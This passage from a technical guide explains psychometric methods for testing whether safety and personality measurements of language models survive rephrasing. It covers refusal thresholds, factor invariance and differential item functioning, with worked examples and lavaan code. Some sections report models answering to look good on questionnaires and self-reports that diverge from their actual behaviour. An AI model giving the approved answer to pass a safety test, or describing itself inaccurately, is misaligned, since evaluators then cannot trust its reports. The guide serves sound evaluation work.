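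Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to 13 models under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing anything risky. The prompts mainly changed the threshold. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing (average threshold 0.30) than under those that stressed answering (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, typical of the study, the lower threshold would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A tester who looked only at the harmful requests might think the model had become better at recognising danger.

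These prompts gave the models different instructions, so they weren't rephrasings. But a change from blunt to polite wording could shift the threshold in the same way, and the same analysis would detect that shift. The evidence on frontier models is thin, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

The calculation needs a small correction when a model refuses everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. As a check that doesn't rely on normal curves, the paper also computes log((a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)) separately for harmful and harmless requests. Here *a* is the number of requests the model newly refuses in the changed condition, and *b* is the number it newly answers. If the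 result is clearly positive for both sets, the model has become more willing to refuse in general.

Whether a general readiness to refuse counts as a bias depends on what the tester wants to measure. If a company only needs a model that never helps with weapons, a model that refuses everything has the required behaviour. But its readiness to refuse is a bias if the score is meant to measure how well it recognises harm.

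### A habit that reverse keying misses

Some models tend to give whichever answer sounds best. Such a model might agree with "I help others" and disagree with "I insult people", which moves the forward and reverse means in opposite directions, just as real kindness would. The formulas above would count this habit as part of the trait.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far socially desirable answers can move a score. Nine models played 50 invented personas and answered a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, every model shifted towards the more desirable end of all five traits. Okada and colleagues then paired statements that were about equally desirable and asked the models which one fitted better. The shift became much smaller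 for most models. The scores also matched the assigned personalities less closely, though the correlation stayed above 0.5 for most models.

This experiment shows what models can do when told to look good, but it doesn't measure how much they do it without being asked. Answering to look good is a risk for safety tests because a question such as "Would you deceive a user?" has one clearly approved answer, which a model could give under every wording.

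### Rephrased questionnaires and a human baseline

People change some of their answers when a question is reworded, so perfect consistency is too strict a standard. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared 17 models with 144 people in the United States. Both groups answered original and rephrased versions of three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. GPT-5 wrote the rephrased versions and two researchers corrected them. Most models kept their answers about as often as people did, but the comparison was lenient because a model failed only if it was an outlier below the human range. Gemma 3 1B and 4B failed on the racism scale in all five runs.

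Jung and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options, and separately changed the colon in "Your answer:" to a question mark. For five of the models, the table shows the share of answers on the sexism questionnaire that stayed the same.

| Model | Statements rephrased | Options reversed | Punctuation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 74% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 27% | 87% |
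| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 19% | 98% |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 53% | 79% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 86% | 86% |

Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B were the most stable of the 17 models under rephrasing, but Llama kept only 27% of its answers when the options were reversed. Its answers probably depended heavily on an option's position in the list, which would also make them less sensitive to the wording of the statement. A tester who only rephrased the statements would have ranked Llama above Mistral-Large. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversing the options changed no more answers than changing the punctuation did, so most of those changes may be ordinary randomness.

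In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a 5-point scale. Reasoning step by step before answering generally increased the variation. They conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

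That conclusion seems too strong. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time is fairly steady, and its standard deviation is 0.3. Fixed habits also score well on this measure, since a model that always answers 5 has a standard deviation of zero. Tosato and colleagues note that larger models gave more extreme scores, which may have left less room for variation.

Paraphrasing increased the variation beyond what question order caused in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not significantly in the 19 smaller ones. This may be because the smaller models' answers depended less on what the questions said, though the study didn't test this.

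### Do stable scores predict behaviour?

Jung and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores with the models' behaviour in related tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The correlations were weakly positive or negative. Within a model family, larger models tended to get less racist questionnaire scores but showed more racial bias in their recommendations. On an index of neighbourhood quality, the gap in favour of white users was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about race or gender may trigger safety training that subtler tasks do not. They used only one task per questionnaire, so other tasks might give different results.

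Questions written for humans may suit language models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this explanation with 300 new items about language model behaviours, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales with alphas from 0.930 to 0.974. The models also replied to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the five qualities the scales are meant to measure.

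The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with ratings by judge models, so they weren't just noise. Guardedness is the most relevant scale for safety, and people rated it more reliably than any other, but its questionnaire scores correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below average on self-reported guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

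A habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain the high alphas, because the gaps between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were at most 0.22 points. This check is weaker for the boldness and verbosity scales, which had few reverse-keyed items. A questionnaire can be reliable and fairly free of agreement bias and still be weak evidence about behaviour.

Relying on judge models may hide the problem. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The evidence that these correlations differ is weak (p = 0.04, not corrected for multiple tests), but it is a reason to include human raters.

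### What to check before calling a stable score a disposition

1. **Fixed habits get no credit.** Run the scoring script on made-up answers from a model that always agrees, one that always picks A and one that always refuses. If any of them appears to have a strong disposition, the items need rebalancing.
2. **Every wording condition has the same balance.** A crossed design ensures this.
3. **The trait and the bias have separate results for each wording.** A wording may change only the bias, as in the example of the formal questionnaire.
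4. **Missing answers are part of the results.** Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tried each questionnaire item up to five times and still got no valid answer for 13% of them. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify which of the nine models had produced it at least 67% of the time, against 11% by chance, so declining to answer is itself a stable habit.
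5. **The approved answer isn't obvious.** Where it is, the tester can offer a choice between equally acceptable answers, or put the model in a situation where it has to act.
6. **The score predicts behaviour.** People should rate at least a sample of what the model does in the setting where it will be used. If the test already consists of realistic requests, the tester should check that the results carry over to requests outside the test.

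## Confirmatory factor analysis across wordings

Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) tries to separate a change in the models' disposition from a change in how the items measure it. For model *m*, item *j* and wording *w*,

$$x_{mjw} = \nu_{jw} + \lambda_{jw}\,\eta_{mw} + \varepsilon_{mjw}$$

where x is the score and η is the model's level on the trait under that wording. The intercept ν is the score to expect from a model whose trait level is zero, the loading λ is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is error. The analysis is confirmatory because the tester decides beforehand which items depend on which trait and sets all other loadings to zero.

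In an invented example, an item is scored from 1 (full help) to 5 (firm refusal), and two models have caution levels of −1 and +1. The table leaves out the error.

| Wording | Intercept | Loading | Model at −1 | Model at +1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Lower intercept | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Lower loading | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

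The lower intercept reduces both scores by half a point, although neither model has become less cautious. The gap between the models is still correct, but their individual scores can't be compared with the baseline. The lower loading halves the gap, so a tester would think the models were more alike than they are.

### The four levels of invariance

The tester starts with a model that allows every intercept and loading to differ between wordings, then requires more and more of them to be equal.

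| Level | What has to be equal across wordings | What the tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which trait | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences between models, and how the trait correlates with other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trait levels under different wordings |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The average and the spread of raw scores |

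Configural invariance would fail if answers to requests about weapons and medicine reflected a single trait of caution when the requests were worded bluntly but two traits when they were worded politely. A single "caution" score would mean different things under the two wordings. Strict invariance would fail if a polite wording made answers more erratic without changing their average. Meredith's definition of invariance excludes such a change, so it requires strict invariance in this linear model. Many testers stop at scalar invariance because they only want to compare averages.

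### The same models answer every wording

When the same models answer both wordings, the right analysis is the one psychologists use when the same people take a test several times. It puts all the answers from one model in one row, with a separate trait for each wording, and estimates how strongly the two traits correlate. Textbook examples of invariance testing often compare separate groups instead, such as women and men. Copying that set-up would treat 100 models under two wordings as 200 different models.

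It also lets the errors for the same item correlate across wordings. A model that refuses requests about locks more often than its general caution would predict will probably do so under both wordings. An analysis that omits these error correlations will fit worse and will probably overestimate the correlation between the traits.

Treating the same models as a separate group under each wording also wastes information. In a simplified calculation, 100 models have a trait with a standard deviation of 1 under each of two wordings, and the trait correlates at 0.9 between them. The standard error of the change in the average is 0.14 if the groups are treated as separate and 0.04 if each model is paired with itself. Only the paired analysis would reliably detect a fall of 0.2.

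In the R package lavaan, a scalar model for three items under a blunt wording (b1 to b3) and a polite one (p1 to p3) looks like this:

```
blunt  =~ NA*b1 + L1*b1 + L2*b2 + L3*b3
polite =~ NA*p1 + L1*p1 + L2*p2 + L3*p3
b1 ~~ p1;   b2 ~~ p2;   b3 ~~ p3
b1 ~ i1*1;  b2 ~ i2*1;  b3 ~ i3*1
p1 ~ i1*1;  p2 ~ i2*1;  p3 ~ i3*1
blunt  ~~ 1*blunt;   blunt  ~ 0*1
polite ~~ polite;    polite ~ 1
```

Repeating a label such as L1 or i1 forces two loadings or intercepts to be equal. The third line lets the errors for each item correlate. The last two lines set the trait's average to 0 and its variance to 1 under the blunt wording, and estimate both under the polite one.

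### Fit indices and their cutoffs

Each model implies certain averages and covariances for the scores, and a statistic called χ² measures how far the data depart from them. Adding restrictions can only make χ² rise or stay the same. If it rises by more than chance would explain, the restrictions are wrong. With large samples, however, even trivial differences become significant, so testers also use fit indices. Two common ones are

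$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\,0)}{df\,(N-1)}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\,0)}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

where *df* is the model's degrees of freedom, *N* is the number of respondents, and χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline model in which no items correlate. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline model's misfit that the tester's model removes, so higher is better. Researchers often cite Hu and Bentler (1999) for cutoffs of at least 0.95 for CFI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA.

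Those cutoffs are for a single model. To compare one level of invariance with the next, Cheung and Rensvold (2002) proposed rejecting the stricter level if CFI falls by more than 0.01. Chen (2007) added changes in RMSEA and in SRMR, which is roughly the average gap between the observed and predicted correlations. For samples above 300, Chen's rule is to reject equal loadings if CFI falls by at least 0.010 and either RMSEA rises by at least 0.015 or SRMR by at least 0.030. For intercepts and error variances, only the SRMR limit changes, to 0.010. In smaller samples, the limits are 0.005 for CFI, 0.010 for RMSEA, and, for SRMR, 0.025 when testing loadings and 0.005 when testing intercepts or error variances. These rules come from simulations of separate groups, so it's uncertain how well they suit rewordings answered by the same models.

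The next table shows invented results for 200 models that answered eight items under two wordings.

| Model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 133 | 95 | 0.976 | 0.045 |
| Metric | 142 | 102 | 0.975 | 0.044 |
| Scalar | 196 | 109 | 0.946 | 0.063 |
| Scalar, with one intercept free | 150 | 108 | 0.974 | 0.044 |
| The same, with equal error variances | 159 | 116 | 0.973 | 0.043 |
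| The same, with equal trait averages | 180 | 117 | 0.961 | 0.052 |

The configural model fits well, and requiring equal loadings barely changes the fit. Requiring equal intercepts lowers CFI by 0.029 and raises RMSEA by 0.019, so full scalar invariance fails. Freeing one item's intercept restores the fit, so that item accounts for nearly all of the problem. Equal error variances are also acceptable. In the last row, χ² rises by 21 for one extra restriction (p < 0.001), so the wording changed the models' average caution.

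### Invariance without stability

The last row matters because all the earlier tests can pass even when behaviour has changed a great deal. Suppose a wording lowers every model's caution by 0.5. On the baseline item, the model at −1 moves to −1.5 and scores 1.8, and the model at +1 moves to 0.5 and scores 3.4. Both scores fall by 0.4, as they do on every other item with a loading of 0.8. The intercepts and loadings have not changed, so scalar invariance still fits perfectly, even though every model is now easier to persuade to do something dangerous.

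As with any shift common to all items, the data would be identical if caution had stayed constant and the intercepts had fallen. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show this for a closely related model of yes-or-no answers. A shift in the trait can replace changes in the intercepts if those changes are proportional to the loadings. For example, a fall of 0.5 in the trait lowers an item with a loading of 0.8 by 0.4 and one with a loading of 0.4 by 0.2. If both items fell by 0.4, scalar invariance would fail, because no single shift in the trait could produce both changes.

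Changes in loadings are ambiguous in the same way. If a wording narrows the two models' caution levels to −0.5 and +0.5, the baseline item gives 2.6 and 3.4, the same scores as when the loading halved. One item can't distinguish these cases. If all the loadings halve together, adding more items doesn't help, and the change will appear in the analysis as a narrower spread in the trait.

A tester who wants to know whether behaviour is stable therefore needs to test the traits as well as the items:

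- **Equal averages.** This detects a wording that makes models more or less cautious in general.
- **Equal variances.** This detects a wording that makes models more alike or more different.
- **A correlation near 1 between the traits.** If the models at −1 and +1 swapped places, the average and the variance would stay the same, but the correlation would be −1.

The correlation must be very high to be reassuring. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1 and the same average under both wordings, the standard deviation of the models' changes is √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.95 gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. On the baseline item, that is a quarter of a point up or down for a typical model. It's better to report the correlation with its confidence interval than to test whether it differs significantly from 1, because a small study might fail to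 detect even a large departure.

A change in the trait's average can also come from an answering habit. If the test includes harmless requests or reverse-keyed items, the tester can model the habit as a separate factor.

### Yes-or-no scores

The equation above assumes scores on a continuous scale, but many safety tests only record whether a model refused. The usual solution is to assume an unobserved tendency to refuse that follows the linear equation, with a refusal whenever it passes a threshold τ. With an intercept of zero and normal errors of variance ψ,

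$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta - \tau}{\sqrt{\psi}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tester then checks whether thresholds, rather than intercepts, are equal across wordings.

A change in threshold can look like a change in loading in refusal rates. With a loading of 0.8, an error variance of 0.36 and a threshold of 0, models at −1 and +1 on the factor refuse 9% and 91% of the time. If a new wording raises the threshold to 0.5, they refuse 2% and 69% of the time. The gap shrinks from 82 points to 68, although the loading is the same, because the more permissive model's refusal rate was already too low to fall much. A linear analysis of the refusal rates might therefore wrongly reject metric invariance.

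Yes-or-no answers also carry no separate information about an item's error variance. A smaller loading and a larger error variance can have the same effect on the probability of refusing, so testers often check loadings and thresholds together. Using the share of refusals over several runs of each item gives a finer score, but the linear model still fits badly near 0% and 100%.

### Small samples

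Twenty items under two wordings make 40 variables. The configural model has 141 quantities to estimate: 40 loadings, 40 intercepts, 40 error variances, 20 error correlations and the correlation between the two traits. Standard maximum-likelihood estimation needs at least 41 models to run and far more to give trustworthy results. As in any study of differences between models, repeated runs of the same models don't make up for having too few.

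Averaging items into groups reduces the number of variables. For example, averaging 40 requests into four groups of ten leaves eight variables across two wordings, instead of 80. However, changes within a group can cancel out.

Researchers can also estimate the loadings and intercepts from many small open models and apply them to a few frontier models. This assumes that the items work the same way in both kinds of model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) warn against taking that for granted, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data. With five or ten models, it's usually more sensible to report paired differences for each item and each model, and to make no claim about factor invariance.

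### Partial and approximate invariance

If only a few items fail, the tester can free their loadings or intercepts and keep the rest equal across wordings, which is called partial invariance. The freed items still help measure the trait under each wording, but an item with a free intercept no longer affects the comparison of averages. By convention, each trait needs at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts.

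The choice of which items to free can determine the result. In an invented example, five items each have a loading of 0.8. Under a new wording, the mean scores of four items fall by 0.4 and that of the fifth falls by 1.0. If the tester treats the four as unchanged, caution fell by 0.5, and the fifth item fell by an extra 0.6 for some other reason. If the tester treats only the fifth as unchanged, caution fell by 1.25, and the other four items scored 0.6 higher than that drop predicts. Both accounts fit the data equally well. The first is simpler, but it's true only if most items kept working the same way.

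Software can estimate how much dropping each restriction would improve the fit. Dropping restrictions one after another on this basis tends to fit chance features of the data, so the tester should reread the paraphrase for a plausible cause and check the result on other models. An obvious cause would be a paraphrase that turns "recover my password" into "get into this account", which no longer says that the account belongs to the user.

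Approximate methods don't require any item to be exactly invariant. In the Bayesian version, the tester assumes beforehand that each difference between wordings comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, the tester expects 95% of the differences to lie within about 0.2 of zero. Wallin and Huang note that the results can depend on this choice, especially when the data contain little information about the common scale, so it's sensible to repeat the analysis with several variances.

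Asparouhov and Muthén (2014) developed alignment mainly for comparisons of many groups, where testing every pair becomes impractical. Eight wordings, for example, make 28 pairs. Alignment works as follows:

1. Fit the configural model, with separate loadings and intercepts for every wording.
2. Choose an average and a variance for the trait under each wording. Changing these changes the loadings and intercepts, but not how well the model fits.
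3. Search for the averages and variances that make the remaining differences between wordings as small and as few as possible.

Leaving out weights for group size, the quantity to minimise is

$$F = \sum_j \sum_{w<w'} \left[ f(\lambda_{jw}-\lambda_{jw'}) + f(\nu_{jw}-\nu_{jw'}) \right], \qquad f(d) = \sqrt[4]{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant. The function f is close to the square root of the size of the difference, so one large difference costs less than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A difference of 0.4 costs about 0.63, while four differences of 0.1 cost about 1.26. In the five-item example, alignment would therefore choose a fall of 0.5 in caution and one unusual item.

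Alignment can mislead because it favours solutions in which only a few items shift. If a polite wording lowers the scores on three of the five items for a reason unrelated to caution, alignment may treat that drop as a real change in caution and flag the two unaffected items. The original version was also built for separate groups, so a tester has to adapt it when the same models answer every wording.

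### Factor models of people and of language models

Most published factor analyses of language models test whether a questionnaire works the same way for models as for people, not whether it survives rewording. They still show how often the analysis fails at the first step.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model answered as 100 different personas, treated as separate respondents. The five-factor model that psychologists use for people fitted their answers badly. Its CFI was 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.24 to 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 to 0.32 for Llama 2, depending on whether the prompt included the earlier questions and answers. Because the five-factor model fitted none of the sets of answers, the researchers didn't test whether loadings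 or intercepts were equal.

The researchers conclude that the questionnaire isn't invariant between people and these models. The low CFI values alone are weaker evidence for this than they look, since human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71. When the researchers analysed each trait separately, GPT-4's best average was 0.78, close to the human 0.79. A more detailed factor model, which gives each trait three parts and adds a general tendency to agree, showed a clearer difference. It fitted people's answers well or nearly so, but the software couldn't find a solution for any of the language models' answers. Some of this may be due to the small sample of 100 respondents for 60 items.

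Reliability coefficients were high despite the poor fit. With earlier answers in the prompt, Llama 2 had the highest average alpha of the three language models (0.94) but the lowest CFI for separate traits (0.49). Its omega was 0.96, but omega means little when the factor model used to calculate it doesn't fit the data.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compared how strongly one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", loaded on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. For GPT-4 it was 0.25, or about 6%. The lower loading looks like a failure of metric invariance, but the 100 GPT-4 "respondents" were repeated runs of one model without personas, and there is little reason to expect runs to differ from each other in the same way people do. The researchers also had to drop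 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoided this problem by using 244 models from 49 families as the respondents. They first checked whether the content of the items in five personality questionnaires suited language models. The original items did not, but adapted ones could. Even so, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. A general tendency to give socially desirable answers might therefore explain why the four traits were so highly correlated.

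For a study of rewording, the 3% is as much of a problem as the merged traits, because the analysis can't estimate loadings well when models barely differ on the trait.

Writing items for language models doesn't guarantee a good fit either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a CFI of 0.528 for a strict five-factor model and 0.646 for a looser one that allowed each item to depend on every factor. The factors were still fairly robust. When the researchers left out one developer's models at a time, 90% to 100% of the items stayed with their original factor. The main exception was verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. So a pattern of factors can repeat even when the exact model is wrong. But small changes in CFI are hard to interpret when the starting value is 0.53, so a tester should revise the factor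 model before comparing wordings.

### The same models in two formats

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) comes closer to comparing wordings. It gave 17 models the same statements, from 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes, in two formats. In the closed format, the model chose a level of agreement from a list. In the open format, it reasoned in free text, and three judge models rated how far it agreed. The formats differ in much more than wording, and the open scores include the judges' errors. In a sample that people checked, the judges recognised only 38% of the authoritarian answers.

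Einwiller and colleagues report that the factor models fitted systematically better with open answers. RMSEA was better for all 14 questionnaires that allow a comparison, and it fell from 0.170 to 0.076 for ASC, a scale of authoritarian aggression, submission and conventionalism. But CFI was better for only eight of them and worse for the other six. No questionnaire reached the usual cutoff on either index in either format.

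The better RMSEA may partly reflect noisier answers. If every answer were random, the items would be uncorrelated, and a factor model with loadings of zero would fit them almost perfectly. Alpha was lower with open answers on 11 of the 14 questionnaires. On a scale of belief in a dangerous world, for example, RMSEA improved slightly, from 0.106 to 0.098, while alpha fell from 0.89 to 0.73 and CFI from 0.91 to 0.84. The fit indices are also calculated as if the 170 rows came from separate respondents, but the rows include ten runs of each model, so they contain much less independent information.

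None of this tests invariance, because the researchers fitted each format separately and never required the loadings or intercepts to be equal. Two formats can each fit a five-factor model well and still have very different loadings. The rates of authoritarian answers also differed between formats. YandexGPT 5 Lite gave such answers to 54% of the aggression items in the closed format and an estimated 0% in the open one. GigaChat's rate on the conventionalism items rose from 50% to nearly 100%, though with an interval from 49% to 100%. Separate fits can't show whether such changes come from the models' attitudes, the items or the judges.

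Results were steadier when Einwiller and colleagues made a smaller change of format, reversing the order of the answer options. The models' average rates of authoritarian answers then correlated with the original rates at 0.93 in the closed format and 0.73 in the open one. Noise in the observed scores lowers these correlations, so the underlying traits could correlate more strongly.

The open format may still be the better test because its scores may better predict a model's behaviour in realistic use, which is a separate question from factor structure. Across 14 models, open scores correlated at 0.65 (interval 0.02 to 0.91) with authoritarian content in replies to realistic requests, while closed scores correlated at 0.01 (−0.47 to 0.61). The intervals are very wide, so the difference is only suggestive.

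The LLM-native questionnaire was designed to measure the same qualities with direct statements and with short scenarios, but the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The scenarios were not rewordings of the statements, so this result doesn't show that paraphrasing would reorder the models. It does show why a tester should estimate the correlation between traits across formats, since each format could have fitted its own factor model perfectly even though the two sets of scores described different things.

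### Network methods and digital twins

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested invariance without assuming a latent trait. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, using information about that person in the prompt. Zhang and Ma mainly compared people with their twins, but also compared twins whose prompts contained different amounts of information. Adding information isn't rephrasing, so neither comparison shows whether a measurement survives a change of wording.

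Their method treats each questionnaire item as a point in a network, and links two items if their answers are still related after accounting for all the others. It then proceeds in two steps:

1. **Configural invariance.** An algorithm looks for clusters of closely linked items in each group and repeats the search on resampled data. The researchers remove unstable items until the groups share the same clusters.
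2. **Metric invariance.** Each item gets a network loading, which is the total strength of its links within its cluster. A permutation test checks whether the loadings differ between the groups by more than chance.

On a 44-item personality questionnaire, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected clusters under all seven kinds of prompt. The model gpt-oss-120b did so under four, DeepSeek V4-Flash under three and Qwen 3.5 Plus under one. Yet metric invariance did not hold in any comparison with people, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. Adding relevant information about the person being simulated made the models' answers more accurate but didn't remove these differences.

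On a 60-item questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had different loadings, though even the human answers didn't form five clean clusters. The researchers had to remove some items before most comparisons, so the conclusions apply only to the remaining items.

Zhang and Ma compared twins from the same language model and found that the five clusters from the 44-item questionnaire generally held when the information in the prompt changed, except with gpt-oss-120b. Loadings differed mainly when the prompt contained little relevant information. This is mild evidence that the structure of a model's answers can survive quite large changes to the prompt, at least when the model is playing a well-described person.

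They chose networks partly because twins' answers vary less than people's. They argue that this would make scalar and strict invariance fail almost automatically in a standard analysis, but that claim seems too strong. CFA allows the variance of the trait to differ between groups, so twins with trait levels between −0.5 and +0.5 could have exactly the same intercepts and loadings as people with levels between −1 and +1.

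The network method also has no equivalent of an intercept. If a rewording lowered every model's score on an item by one point, the links between the items would stay the same, and the method would detect no difference. This is a serious limitation for a safety test, where the level of refusal usually matters most.

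## Differential item functioning: finding the items that rephrasing changes

When a factor model shows that scores under two wordings aren't comparable, the tester needs to know which items are responsible. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if language models with the same level of the trait answer it differently under the two wordings. A difference in the item's overall refusal rate isn't enough to show DIF, because that rate also changes when the models' general caution differs between the wordings.

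### Matching models on the trait

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure sorts respondents into bands by their scores on other items, then compares the two conditions within each band. In a hypothetical example, a tester wants to know whether rephrasing a request changes how 240 models respond. All the models first answer a set of anchor items in the same wording. The tester sorts them into three bands of 80 by the number of anchor items they refused, then randomly gives half of each band the original request and the other half the rephrased one.

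| Caution on the anchors | Refused the original (of 40) | Refused the rephrased version (of 40) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 12 | 2.33 |
| Middle | 30 | 22 | 2.45 |
| High | 38 | 34 | 3.35 |

In the low band, the odds of refusal are 20 to 20 for the original and 12 to 28 for the rephrased version, which gives a ratio of 2.33. The common odds ratio combines the bands:

$$\alpha = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad S = \sum_k \frac{A_k D_k}{N_k}, \qquad T = \sum_k \frac{B_k C_k}{N_k}$$

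In band *k*, A models refused the original and B answered it, C refused the rephrased version and D answered it, and N is their total. Here the ratio is 16.6/6.6, so among equally cautious models, the odds of refusing the original are about 2.5 times the odds of refusing the rephrased version (95% interval 1.4 to 4.6, p = 0.005).

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to an index, −2.35 ln(α), which here is −2.17. The minus sign means that models refuse the new wording less often. ETS treats an effect as negligible if the index is smaller than 1 in absolute value, and as large only if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. With a standard error of 0.73, this index is not quite significantly greater than 1 in absolute value, so the effect counts as moderate. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots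 Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, under which any significant odds ratio of at least 2 is large.

The tester assigned the wordings at random, so the two halves should be about equally cautious even without matching. Matching is essential when different models answered each wording, as when a tester compares old results with new ones. The method also needs many models. With 30 models instead of 240 and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 14.

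This design can't show whether the effect is specific to the item. The anchors stayed in one wording, so the new phrasing might have lowered refusals on any request. To find out, the tester has to give the anchors in both wordings too.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if the odds ratio is the same at every level of the trait, and non-uniform if it varies. In the example, the three ratios differ by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.93), so they show no sign of non-uniform DIF. The refusal rate still falls by 20 points in the low and middle bands but only 10 in the high band, because the same change in odds makes less difference to a rate near 100%. As Wallin and Huang point out, a single DIF coefficient can hide such differences, so it helps to report the probabilities as well.

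Now suppose that the three bands had refused the rephrased version 28, 30 and 32 times. The least cautious models would refuse more often than before and the most cautious ones less often. The common odds ratio would be 0.91, and total refusals would barely change, from 88 to 90. Mantel–Haenszel would miss the effect, but logistic regression can detect it:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{refuse}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (S \times G)$$

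S is the model's score on the anchors, and G is 0 for the original wording and 1 for the new one. The tester fits the equation with S alone, adds G to test for uniform DIF, and then adds the interaction between S and G to test for non-uniform DIF. In this second example, the interaction is significant (p ≈ 0.01).

Item response methods replace the anchor score with an estimate of the latent trait. For the item under test, the probability of refusal under wording *w* is

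$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\big(a_w(\theta - b_w)\big)$$

while each anchor item keeps the same a and b in both conditions. The tester fits one version in which a and b are equal across wordings and one in which they can differ, then checks whether the second fits significantly better. A change in b alone is uniform DIF, and a change in a is non-uniform DIF.

The extra work is worthwhile if some items separate models more sharply than others. Two models with the same number of refusals can then differ in caution, depending on which items they refused. If the two conditions also contain different kinds of models, matching on the number of refusals can make items appear to have DIF when they don't.

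The number of flagged items depends heavily on the procedure. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students with six chatbots, each of which took the same tests 20 times. On a 22-item chemistry test, Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 items and logistic regression flagged ten. On a 40-item entrance exam, the numbers were 29 and ten. Part of the gap arises because the logistic procedure also required a minimum improvement in fit before flagging an item. A more serious problem with the 17 flagged items is that the researchers matched respondents on their scores on the other 21 items, most of which Mantel–Haenszel had also flagged.

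### When the same models answer both wordings

A tester can usually give every model both wordings, in separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. The tester can then compare each model with itself. If each model is treated as a separate band, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio becomes the number of models that refused only the original wording divided by the number that refused only the rephrased one, and the significance test becomes McNemar's.

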